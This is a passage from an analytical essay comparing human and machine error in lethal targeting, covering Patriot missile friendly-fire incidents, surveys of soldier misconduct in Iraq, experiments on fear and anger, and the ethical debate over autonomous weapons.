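- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air.

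The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the jet's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it. The ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", but means that it was largely cut off from headquarters, not that it fired without a human decision.

The crew's trust in the computer was only part of the explanation. Their battery had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before, and they were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. Central Command concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The crew also had very little evidence that the computer was wrong, so it is hard to call this automation bias.

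Commanders responded by adding friction. They ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode. Later in the campaign, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the computer classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". A launcher fired as soon as it was ready. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot died. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. The safeguard failed because the officer didn't know, or didn't remember, that a launcher in automatic mode would fire once it was ready.

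### Training and trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. The board estimated that the about 60 Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to kill someone.

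The same Patriot record can look excellent or terrible because friendly sorties far outnumbered missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles, and none did any damage. They shot down friendly aircraft on two of 41,000 sorties, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000. Those two shootdowns were 18% of the 11 engagements by American units, a rate that Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls unacceptable.

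In a review requested by the general in charge of the army's air defence centre, Hawley puts most of the blame on decisions made years earlier. Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but training did not cover this and consisted largely of rote drills. In a 2003 briefing, the army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills crews needed to keep track of aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley says his 1992 warning about relying on the automatic mode had no effect.

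The board's remedy was to give operators more control. Hawley agrees that crews need more expertise and should learn when to distrust the system, but he is less hopeful that this will be enough. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. He calls it unreasonable to expect them to do this reliably, and notes that similar errors recurred in later tests. He also thinks that a mass missile attack would overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot.

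The response to the F/A-18 shootdown shows that caution also has risks. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, and luckily no more missiles came.

### What a fair comparison would need

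These cases are famous because of how they ended, and people cite them for different views. Those who want a human to have the last word can cite Petrov's doubt, and their opponents can cite the Vincennes, where frightened people ignored better data. Those who think the human will just defer to the machine can cite the Patriot cases. If the five launches in 1983 had been real, the same reasoning would have made Petrov disastrously wrong. Patriot crews hit nine real missiles with the same trust in their software that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew, but few people write about those hits. Nobody has counted how often officers dismiss alarms, or how often they are right to.

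The circumstances also differed too much to draw conclusions about people in general from the outcomes. Petrov had several minutes and expert knowledge of the system, and his bunker was not under fire. Rogers was in a gun battle and learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had one minute and almost no outside information, and Petrov might well have fired too in their position.

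A fair test would give the same set of tracks, with the same time limit, to people working alone, to the machine alone, and to people using the machine. The researchers would know what each track really was, so they could count hits and false alarms and calculate sensitivity and threshold for each arrangement. Fogarty recommended an exercise that could supply some of this data, in which target drones would fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to simulated attackers.

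Such a test would have to be very large because errors are rare. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 20,000, testers would need about 60,000 friendly tracks without a mistake. They could use fewer, harder tracks, but would then learn the error rate only for hard cases. Crews in an exercise also know that nobody is trying to kill them, so testers would learn little about the effects of fear. Laboratory measures of automation bias have the same limitation.

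## Fear, anger and revenge among soldiers and police, 2003 to 2012

Fogarty's team had to reconstruct the fear aboard the Vincennes from tapes and memories. Eighteen years later, the US Army asked troops fighting in Iraq about their anger, their losses and their treatment of civilians as part of a mental health survey, which appears in the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006).

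### What troops in Iraq admitted

Between August and October 2006 the team anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), a summary for the army, reports that about 10% of the troops said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant or damaged Iraqi property. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. The ratio was about the same for soldiers who had seen a lot of combat and for those who screened positive for a mental health problem.

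Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* uses the survey to argue for robots without anger. It quotes the findings that 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines would not commit themselves to reporting a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, and that 17% of each group agreed with treating all non-combatants as insurgents. Violations were more common among those with combat experience, particularly those who had lost a team member.

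These percentages are uncertain. According to HuffPost, officials said the team had picked units with the most combat exposure, so the rates for all American troops in Iraq were probably lower. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) also gives different figures for the same 1,320 soldiers. It says 13% reported damaging property, which is more than the 10% for all mistreatment, and only 44% were willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. It doesn't explain the difference. Respondents were also describing their own conduct, which some people will play down even in an anonymous survey.

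Most angry soldiers admitted no misconduct, even though they were nearly twice as likely as other soldiers to admit it. If half the troops had counted as angry, an overall rate of 10% would mean that roughly 13% of the angry soldiers and 7% of the others admitted misconduct.

The 10% includes no killings. It also covers only harm that the respondents themselves considered unnecessary, so most of it probably didn't come from mistaking civilians for insurgents. The survey is therefore evidence about willingness to mistreat people. It can't show whether angry soldiers were worse at identifying fighters. It is plausible that they killed more civilians, but the survey doesn't show that either.

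### Was anger the cause?

Soldiers who see more fighting have more to be angry about, and they also have more chances to mistreat civilians because they meet more of them in tense situations. Arkin cites a 1975 study of Vietnam that found an even steeper pattern. All the men in heavy combat had seen atrocities or taken part in killing non-combatants, compared with a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat. But the study counted witnesses as well as killers, so it may largely measure where the men were.

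Warner and colleagues tried to separate some of these factors in a survey of 421 soldiers from one infantry brigade in 2008. Soldiers who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of admitting that they had unnecessarily damaged property or hit or kicked someone. After the researchers allowed for combat exposure, depression, rank, age and other differences, PTSD made no difference, but each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure still raised the odds by about 7%, so ten extra points roughly doubled them.

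Only 28 soldiers had admitted such acts, which is very few for a model with that many variables. The model also left out anger, so it is better evidence against PTSD as a cause than against anger as one.

*Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War* (2013) found that aggression was more closely associated with misconduct than anything else in the study. Its coefficient was 0.30, where 0 means no association, compared with 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and 0.04 for PTSD. But aggression is very similar to misconduct, so someone who often lashes out will score high on both, whatever he felt when he kicked a civilian.

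Some of that aggression may also predate the war. *Understanding changes in aggression among U.S. army soldiers* (2023) followed 8,558 soldiers through deployment, and those who were more aggressive beforehand tended to experience more trauma during it. Part of the link between combat and misconduct could therefore arise because more aggressive soldiers are more likely to end up in combat.

Distress can also follow misconduct. In *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the Department of Defense told Congress that the theory that mental health problems cause violations "has not been established". The department thought it more likely that troops sometimes do things in combat that they later feel guilty or depressed about. It had an interest in this explanation and also called its ethics training "the finest in the world", but a survey taken at one moment can't rule the explanation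 out.

Revenge has somewhat better support, because the loss of a comrade stood out among combat experiences. Warner and colleagues mention veterans who describe uncontrollable rage after such a death. But a unit that has just lost someone is usually in a dangerous place, so its members may be frightened as well as vengeful. Comparing the same soldiers' behavior before and after the death would help, but an anonymous one-off survey doesn't allow that.

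### An hour of training

In late 2007, the general commanding an American division in Iraq ordered ethics training for all his soldiers. Each session took 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders below them, who taught their own subordinates, down to small groups who served together. The groups watched and discussed clips from feature films, and their leaders used a script to guide the discussion. In one clip, from *Platoon*, soldiers attack villagers in a rage. In another, from *Black Hawk Down*, the central question is whether a child is a fighter.

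Warner and colleagues compared two random samples from a brigade of about 3,500. The first group answered in August 2007, and the second answered three to four months after the training.

| What soldiers reported | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
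| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Met an ethical situation and didn't know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, since it is based on only 24 soldiers before and 14 after. The other changes are too large to be due to chance.

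Every brigade in the division took the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and something else may have changed over those months. If anything, though, one would have expected conduct to get worse, because the soldiers in the second sample had seen somewhat more combat, and in the army's wider 2007 survey misconduct was more common among soldiers who had been in Iraq longer.

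A bigger worry is that the soldiers' own leaders had told them what the right answers were. Warner and colleagues think this had little effect, because the survey was anonymous and came months later. Their argument is more convincing for some rows than for others. Soldiers can easily say they would report a friend even if they would not. The drop in reported mistreatment by other people is harder to explain this way, although loyalty could have led some soldiers to protect their comrades in the survey too.

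Even if the true effect was half as large, it was substantial for about an hour of discussion. The brigade was still fighting the same war, presumably with much the same fear and anger. The training added friction by making leaders' expectations clear and increasing the chance that soldiers would report a comrade. The results concern willingness to mistreat people. Nobody tested whether the soldiers got better at recognising fighters, even though the clip about the child dealt with that problem.

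### Anger and fear in the laboratory

Unlike a survey, an experiment can induce anger, at least mildly, in some participants and not others. *Emotion Guided Threat Detection* (Baumann and DeSteno, 2010) reports five experiments on how emotion affects the recognition of guns. According to an interview with Jolie Baumann in Northeastern University's *3Qs*, participants wrote essays meant to bring on an emotion such as anger, sadness or happiness. They then looked at photographs of people and judged very quickly whether each person was holding a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet or a camera.

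Angry participants more often mistook harmless objects for guns, but not guns for harmless objects. If anger simply blurred perception, both errors should have become more common. Anger therefore seems mainly to have lowered the threshold for judging that an object was a gun, and to have reduced participants' ability to tell the two apart only slightly, if at all.

The researchers also varied how many guns participants expected to see. Angry participants who expected few guns no longer showed the bias, while calm participants who expected many did. So anger seems to cause the bias at least partly by making people expect a threat. This is close to the scenario fulfilment that Fogarty's experts suspected aboard the Vincennes. It doesn't require strong emotion, so a calm soldier with a bad intelligence briefing could make the same mistake.

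Bill Lewinski, the director of a police-research institute, called the work solid but warned in Police1 against applying it too broadly to police shootings. The caution seems fair, because the participants judged photographs, nobody was in danger, and anger from writing an essay may differ in kind from anger after a friend's death.

The Dutch psychologist Arne Nieuwenhuys and his colleagues tested police under conditions closer to real danger in *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012). Thirty-six officers faced suspects who appeared suddenly on video. Some suspects had a gun and fired, and others had no gun and surrendered. In one condition, a cannon could shoot small plastic bullets at the officers, and in the other it was off.

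With the cannon on, officers shot more often at suspects who were surrendering, reacted faster to suspects with guns, and aimed less accurately. The researchers found a response bias toward shooting, meaning that officers had a lower threshold for firing. The officers' eye movements did not seem to change, so they were apparently looking at the same things but acting more on what they expected.

The invented crew in the worked example hit 70 lawful targets and 90 civilians. If fear lowered the crew's threshold by half a standard deviation without changing its sensitivity, it would hit about 85 lawful targets and 195 civilians. The officers' real shift in threshold may have been smaller or larger. Some lowering of the threshold is also reasonable for someone under fire.

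Later studies partly support this. *Response Inhibition and Shooting Performance Under Threat*, a thesis, cites 2018 research linking the tendency to shoot under high threat to weaker response inhibition (the ability to stop oneself from acting). *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers’ actions* (Renden, Landman and colleagues, 2017) examined officers making an arrest. More anxious officers communicated worse, and their use of force was less proportionate. But their choice of action depended only on the level of threat, not on anxiety. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that fear itself makes people shoot, although officers have more time to think during an arrest than when a suspect suddenly appears.

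Practice also helps with some of the effects of fear. In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had 27 officers do a shooting exercise against an opponent who sometimes fired back with coloured soap cartridges. At first, anxiety made everyone's aim worse. The officers who then trained under fire no longer lost accuracy when they were anxious. This result concerns accuracy, not the decision to fire. The thesis describes an experiment on that decision, in which a short course of exercises in stopping one's own responses reduced the number of civilians people shot in a simulation. The simulation involved no threat, so it doesn't show whether the training would also help people who are afraid.

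### Hugh Thompson and the people who stop killings

None of these experiments could have captured the effect of emotion at My Lai. On 16 March 1968, American infantrymen killed several hundred unarmed people in that South Vietnamese village (347 by an American count, 504 according to a Vietnamese memorial). The company had recently lost men to mines and booby traps, and its officers had told the soldiers to expect only the enemy there. Revenge, fear and orders all pushed the soldiers toward killing. The dead included infants, so poor discrimination can't explain the massacre.

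Hugh Thompson, a 24-year-old helicopter pilot, saw the bodies from the air. He landed between a group of soldiers and the villagers they were advancing on, and told his two crewmen to shoot the Americans if they opened fire on the villagers. He then persuaded other pilots to fly those villagers out. One of his crew climbed into a ditch full of corpses and pulled out a living child. When Thompson reported what he had seen, his superiors ordered the killing to stop. Some of the riflemen had also refused to take part in it.

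Thompson was furious that day, so anger can also work in favour of restraint. He decided to act while he was further from the victims than the men killing them were, which doesn't fit Grossman's curve. He also had a better view than most of those men, no orders to attack the village, and a helicopter with machine guns. Without these advantages, pity might have achieved much less.

The army first reported My Lai as a victory. It gave Thompson a medal with a citation that said he had rescued a child from crossfire. There had been no crossfire, and he threw the medal away. In 1998 he received a medal with an honest citation. His story is known because journalists and investigators uncovered the massacre.

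Most acts of restraint happen outside massacres and attract little attention. Military Review (2015) discusses four Navy SEALs in Afghanistan who had to decide whether to kill some shepherds who had come across their hiding place. They let the shepherds go, and three of the four died in the Taliban attack that followed. Without the attack, few people would have heard of the decision. Wrongful killings are easier to investigate than decisions not to shoot, because they leave a body, relatives and sometimes an inquiry. A soldier who stops a friend from hurting someone may also keep quiet to protect the friend.

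Wrongful killings also go unrecorded, though investigators at least look for them. An official review quoted by Time found that troops had been reluctant to report incidents, possibly out of loyalty, fear for their careers or a feeling that the act was justified.

Warner and colleagues made one of the few attempts to count restraint, by asking soldiers whether they had stopped a member of their unit from mistreating a non-combatant. Before the training, 20 of 397 said they had, nearly as many as the 24 who said they had hit or kicked someone themselves. The researchers didn't ask why soldiers stepped in, so the answers don't distinguish pity from discipline or fear of punishment, and people may exaggerate their good deeds. After the training, only 12 of 421 reported stopping anyone. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean that the brigade's conduct got worse, since the drop could be chance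 or there could have been less to stop. The number who had witnessed mistreatment also fell, from 34 to 12.

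## The argument over weapons without emotions, since 2007

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, saw the army's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq as a reason to take some lethal decisions away from people. The US Army Research Office was already paying him to study how an armed robot could follow the law of war, and his first technical reports came out in 2007. He argued that a robot could behave better than soldiers do, and that this would save civilians even if the robot still made mistakes.

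### Arkin's six reasons

Arkin thinks it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the law of war amid the horror of a battlefield, even after training as soldiers. He then gives six reasons why a robot might do better, and these advantages would have different effects.

| Why a robot might do better | What would change |
|---|---|
| It doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure | Threshold |
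| It could carry better sensors, including radar that works through walls | Sensitivity |
| It feels no fear or anger | Mostly threshold |
| It need not fall into scenario fulfilment | Sensitivity and threshold |
| It can combine information from many sources quickly | Sensitivity, and the number of decisions |
| It could watch the soldiers beside it and report their violations | The soldiers' willingness to commit them |

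The most convincing argument is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to see whether a man is holding a rifle may die if he is, and danger made the Dutch police officers more likely to shoot people who were surrendering. A robot could take the risk of waiting. But a robot that a person steers from a safe place has the same advantage, so the argument supports moving people out of danger, not necessarily letting software choose targets. It also holds only if commanders are willing to lose the robot. An army that owns only a few may well want them to shoot first.

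Arkin cites the Vincennes as a case of scenario fulfilment, in which people interpret information to fit what they already expect, and says a robot could avoid this error. But a programmer's expectations can have much the same effect as a sailor's. In 2003, the Patriot system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a British jet met them.

Arkin also repeats Marshall's unreliable ratio of fire, and treats the riflemen's supposed reluctance to fire as a failing, a lack of "offensive spirit". If Marshall was right, this would weaken Arkin's argument, because replacing reluctant riflemen with robots would remove a great deal of restraint.

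### The ethical governor

To make a robot follow the law, Arkin designed what he calls an ethical governor. One part of the robot's software proposes an attack, and the governor checks the proposal before the weapon can fire:

1. It looks for a prohibition. If the law of war or the rules of engagement forbid the attack, it blocks it.
2. It looks for an obligation. Unless the robot's orders require it to attack this target, it blocks the attack.
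3. It estimates the harm to civilians and their property. If that exceeds the limit for a target of this importance, it blocks the attack.

Suppose the robot proposes to fire a missile at a truck full of fighters. No rule protects the truck, and the orders authorize the attack, but the software estimates that the missile would kill three bystanders, and the limit is two. The robot holds fire, as it does by default unless an attack passes every check.

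Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, told the army that his team had tested the governor on a simulated drone, in scenarios they had developed for the purpose. They also programmed a form of guilt, which is consistent with a case for weapons without emotions because it amounts to an automatic rule that changed the robot's behaviour after an unethical action.

These tests showed that software can apply such rules once people have written them down and what is in view has been correctly identified, but not that a robot can tell who is a combatant. Arkin lists identifying combatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve, along with putting the law into a form a computer can use.

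The invented machine in the worked example misclassified 45 of 900 civilians as lawful targets. If the rules allow attacks on anyone the software labels a combatant, even a flawless governor would allow attacks on all 45. The wrong labels would also distort the estimate of civilian harm, because a civilian labeled as a fighter is not counted as a bystander. If the software mislabeled two of the three people near the truck as fighters, it would predict only one civilian death and approve the missile.

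The governor could reduce such errors by requiring near-certainty before it treats anyone as a combatant, but that higher threshold would also stop it from engaging some real combatants. Arkin wants to protect civilians without losing military performance, and only better recognition could achieve that.

### Telling who is a combatant

Noel Sharkey made this objection early. In 2013, he and Lucy Suchman argued that autonomous weapons lacked the technology to follow the rules on distinction and proportionality.

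The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, describes the difficulty of identifying lawful targets. Software has to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, from many angles and in poor light, while its sensors are moving. Better image recognition makes this easier, but carrying a weapon does not make someone a combatant. In many parts of the world men carry guns as a matter of honour, and neutral troops and peacekeepers carry them too. The law protects a gravely wounded soldier, who may look exactly like one lying in ambush.

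Sparrow thought that a machine would need something like human-level intelligence to make these judgments. AI has advanced enormously since he wrote, so we can no longer safely assume that this requirement puts the problem out of reach. But if sensors can't detect any difference between a fighter and the farmer next to him, the two bell curves overlap and even a more intelligent machine will confuse them.

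Sparrow also concedes that critics have overstated their case. There are few civilians in a battle between submarines, and tanks and military aircraft mostly look different from cars and airliners. He thinks autonomous weapons might prove more reliable than people in such settings. Some hard cases would remain, such as a warship whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. It is no longer a threat, but it may look the same on radar as one that is ready to fight.

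Arkin has suggested that a human operator could watch the robot's reasoning and step in. Sparrow answers that a robot which has to consult an operator is slower and cannot work where communications fail. He adds that if we cannot trust a machine to judge a case, we cannot trust it to detect when its judgment is unreliable. That goes too far, since a nurse who can't diagnose a rash may still know when to fetch a doctor. But it is a reasonable worry about situations unlike anything in the machine's training, where it may assign high confidence to a wrong judgment.

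Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws the line on autonomous weapons in nearly the same place as Sparrow. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by flagging contradictions in what he was hearing, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In close ground combat he wants a person to decide, because in his view AI "computes; it does not judge". He gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

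His own story does not support this very well. A commander who had been fighting for 20 hours, with every report pointing the same way, made the kind of mistake that Arkin hopes robots will avoid. How often software is wrong matters more to the child than whether it judges or merely computes. Ramos then immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. This is a better argument for keeping a person in charge, because it gives a reason to want someone accountable, but it isn't evidence that people are better at recognising targets.

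### Compassion and real soldiers

Human Rights Watch has called compassion a key safeguard against the killing of civilians, and one that autonomous weapons would lack. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), gives the fullest reply. Heller, a professor of international law, thinks critics are comparing robots with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his temper. He collects a good deal of research on how real ones perform:

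- In a Norwegian study, 59% of extremely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom they could not positively identify as combatants.
- American infantry on a realistic shooting course shot at more targets under high stress, both friends and foes.
- Army Rangers and Navy SEALs in simulated combat suffered a bigger loss of mental performance than alcohol intoxication produces.

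The infantry result looks like a lower threshold for shooting, since soldiers shot more of everyone. The Norwegian figure is harder to interpret without a group of rested cadets for comparison. Most of Milgram's volunteers in the remote version obeyed to the end without being deprived of sleep.

Sharkey would rather spend money on soldiers' ethical training than on what he calls "hopeware". Heller is pessimistic about training, citing American and Canadian military reviews that found little benefit in teaching people about their biases, particularly for decisions made in seconds. But those reviews are about errors of reasoning. In the brigade that Warner and colleagues surveyed, soldiers reported much less mistreatment of civilians after about an hour of discussion. Training may well make soldiers more willing to follow the rules without much improving their ability to recognise a fighter.

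Heller also argues that compassion rarely has any effect, because it makes no difference to a bombardier at 25,000 feet and cannot stop a soldier from killing someone by mistake. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. These estimates are far apart, but if either is roughly right, identifying people correctly matters more than pity or revenge.

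Pity and recognition may be connected, though. In *AI, war and (in)humanity*, the law lecturer Joanna Wilson (2025) grants that emotions lead to revenge killings and cruelty. But Wilson regards emotion as part of moral judgment, and thinks that empathy and caution help people notice what matters in a confusing situation. Someone who dreads killing a child might look again at a small figure by the road, and a second look can improve sensitivity as well as delay the shot. This is plausible, but Wilson offers no measurements. It also depends on the emotion, because anger made participants in Baumann and DeSteno's experiments see guns that weren't there. And a programmer can make a machine cautious without empathy by setting a high threshold.

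Some critics value mercy towards enemy soldiers too. Heller discusses an incident at Anzio in the Second World War, in which British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather who had forgotten that he was exposed. They decided to scare him away. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where their trenches were. Heller has some sympathy with the sergeant, and points out that a soldier who goes free may kill someone later. A machine would remove almost all restraint of this kind. But the loss would fall on soldiers, and would not make the killing any less discriminate.

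Heller plays down the loss by saying that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill when the law allows it. His source is a statistic about how many soldiers fired at the enemy in Vietnam. It closely resembles Marshall's claim about that war, so it deserves the same suspicion. Soldiers can also fire towards an enemy without being willing to kill him.

### A comparison without the numbers

Heller writes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons follow the law better than soldiers ever have. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply that this is "an article of faith". They traced two of his figures for machine accuracy to the companies selling the systems. One figure, nearly 95% certainty in detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for a system meant for shopping malls and hotels.

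Even if accurate, a figure of that kind would be little guide to how the system would perform on a battlefield. If the system correctly classified 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people, and one mall visitor in 100 carried a gun, about five of every six alarms would be false. Combatants may also camouflage their rifles to fool the system, which mall visitors have no reason to do.

The figures for people are no better. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks how anyone can compare machines' errors with soldiers' when there are no statistics on the latter. The misidentification estimates that Heller cites give the share of civilians killed who were mistaken for fighters. They cannot provide a false-alarm rate because they don't include the civilians whom soldiers assessed and correctly left alone.

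Bo also thinks it is wrong to compare people with machines, because most armed forces plan to combine them. A person may approve a target that software proposed from data that other people labelled, and if the strike is wrong, it can be hard to say whose error it was. This fairly describes the target lists in Gaza. Heller's question is still meaningful, though, because an experimenter can test people, machines and teams of both on the same cases. Heller has since responded to both articles in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

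### Respect for the person killed

Other critics would object even to a machine that made fewer mistakes. Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, argued that a human should decide afresh each time whether to use lethal force. He also pointed out that a person facing a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity.

Sparrow tries to work out what would be wrong with letting a robot pick the target, starting from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. This means that an attack must express an attitude towards him and not merely towards the situation. If a robot picks the target, nobody seems to have taken any attitude towards him. But Sparrow points out that an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know whom it will kill either, and that one could say the officer who sends out the robot has the required relationship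 with its victims. Heller adds that the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, goes after any submarine within range, and that soldiers have long fired into areas where they only suspected an enemy was hiding.

Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Mutilating a corpse hurts nobody, but it is a war crime because people understand it as an expression of contempt. He thinks most people understand killing by robot the same way, and that this is enough to justify a ban. He admits, though, that the theory behind the ban is weaker than some critics have claimed. In a reply also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves dispute his distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones.

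The appeal to convention is vulnerable because conventions change. If people get used to autonomous weapons, as they did to submarines and bombers, the disrespect would presumably fade. Until then the argument has some force, but findings about error rates could not confirm or refute it.

Sparrow has another objection that does concern errors. Arkin sets the standard at what soldiers achieve, but Sparrow thinks the standard for avoiding deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians should be perfection. He argues that nobody could excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that others usually kill three. This seems right as a rule for blaming people, but using it to choose between two weapons would mean ignoring that one kills a third fewer civilians.

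### Calm killing and angry commanders

Arkin's case depends on emotion being an important cause of war crimes. James Dawes (2022), in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, argues that it is not. Dawes, a scholar who has worked with war criminals from the Second World War, wrote the paper for Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. He says decades of research have found no personality type that sets perpetrators apart. Institutions turn ordinary people into killers by teaching them that the enemy is inferior and leading them step by step to worse acts. Software can learn the same prejudices from its data.

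The research on personality is good evidence against the idea that sadists commit most atrocities, but weaker evidence against emotion as a cause, because ordinary people also fly into rages. The 2006 survey did not settle whether anger contributed to misconduct. Dawes has a stronger case when he says that atrocities account for only a small part of civilian harm, and that most of it comes from mistakes and from collateral damage that armies have come to regard as normal. Heller, who disagrees with him on almost everything else, also thinks that mistakes kill more civilians than cruelty does.

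Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, counter Arkin's argument by pointing out that some of the worst killing in history was systematic and calm. In the Boer War, British commanders organised drives across the country like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American planners measured progress by body count, which rewarded units for killing as many suspected enemies as possible. Anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing could count as a suspect.

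Renic and Schwarz explain how this happens using three ideas from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. Authorisation lets people feel that a higher authority has answered the moral question for them. Routine breaks the killing into small tasks, leaving fewer moments when anyone might object. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem not to matter. They think autonomous weapons strengthen all three, because operators defer to the machine, attend to their own small part of the process and see people as data. They stress that they are not equating these weapons with genocide.

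Their examples show that calm people can commit atrocities, which is a problem for Arkin. They are also a problem for anyone who relies on compassion as a safeguard, because people carried out all of this killing and their capacity for pity did not stop it. The examples don't show that machines would make such killing more common. Vietnam is the most useful case because it separates the rule from the person applying it. The rule about clothing was a terrible way to identify fighters, but a soldier could at least ignore it, whereas a machine with the same rule would apply it every time.

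An attack by an emotionless weapon can still be shaped by human emotion. Arkin lists eleven explanations for war crimes. Using a robot would remove several of them, such as a young soldier's immaturity, frustration or pleasure in killing, but not unclear orders, turnover among commanders, an enemy who is hard to define or pressure for a high body count. Heller unintentionally strengthens this point by insisting that autonomous weapons decide nothing and only carry out rules people have given them. If so, when a commander sets those rules in anger, the attacks will reflect that anger.

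A commander may be calmer than a rifleman, because he usually sets the rules in advance, in less danger and perhaps with a lawyer present. Heller wants to concentrate human judgment at this stage, by having people certify in advance that a weapon can carry out a particular mission lawfully. A monograph from the US Army War College Press (2026) similarly urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole process of an attack, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. Rules in software also leave a record, so investigators could see who changed which rule.

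On the other hand, a commander's mistake or desire for revenge reaches much further than a soldier's, because a commander who loosens the settings lowers the threshold for every weapon under his control, while an enraged rifleman lowers only his own. In the worked example, a change of this kind tripled the number of civilians the machine hit. David Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, expects these weapons to make the use of force more ethical, but he assumes responsible design and experienced operators who know the law well. Dawes answers this kind of argument by arguing that weapons spread and that some of their future owners will care little about the law.

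Political leaders also decide how many wars there are. In the online survey that Arkin ran for the army, 69% of participants thought that robots would make wars easier to start. This was only opinion, but the typical respondent was a young man with a positive attitude to technology, so the sample probably wasn't biased against robots. Heller considers the risk of easier wars the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. He thinks that critics understate it, because a weapon that killed fewer civilians would remove another reason for governments to hesitate. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

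### Refusing an unlawful order

Soldiers can refuse to kill, as some did at My Lai. Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that an autonomous weapon could not resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Heller answers that programmers could lock the basic rules of the law into the weapon, so that it would never attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, whoever gave the order. In Arkin's survey, 59% of participants thought that a robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical.

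A lock of this kind would stop a soldier who wanted revenge, and probably a local commander too. But Arkin's design lets people change even the permanent rules if they have special permission, which requires two keys. A government that wanted a massacre would presumably hold both keys, or would buy weapons without a lock.

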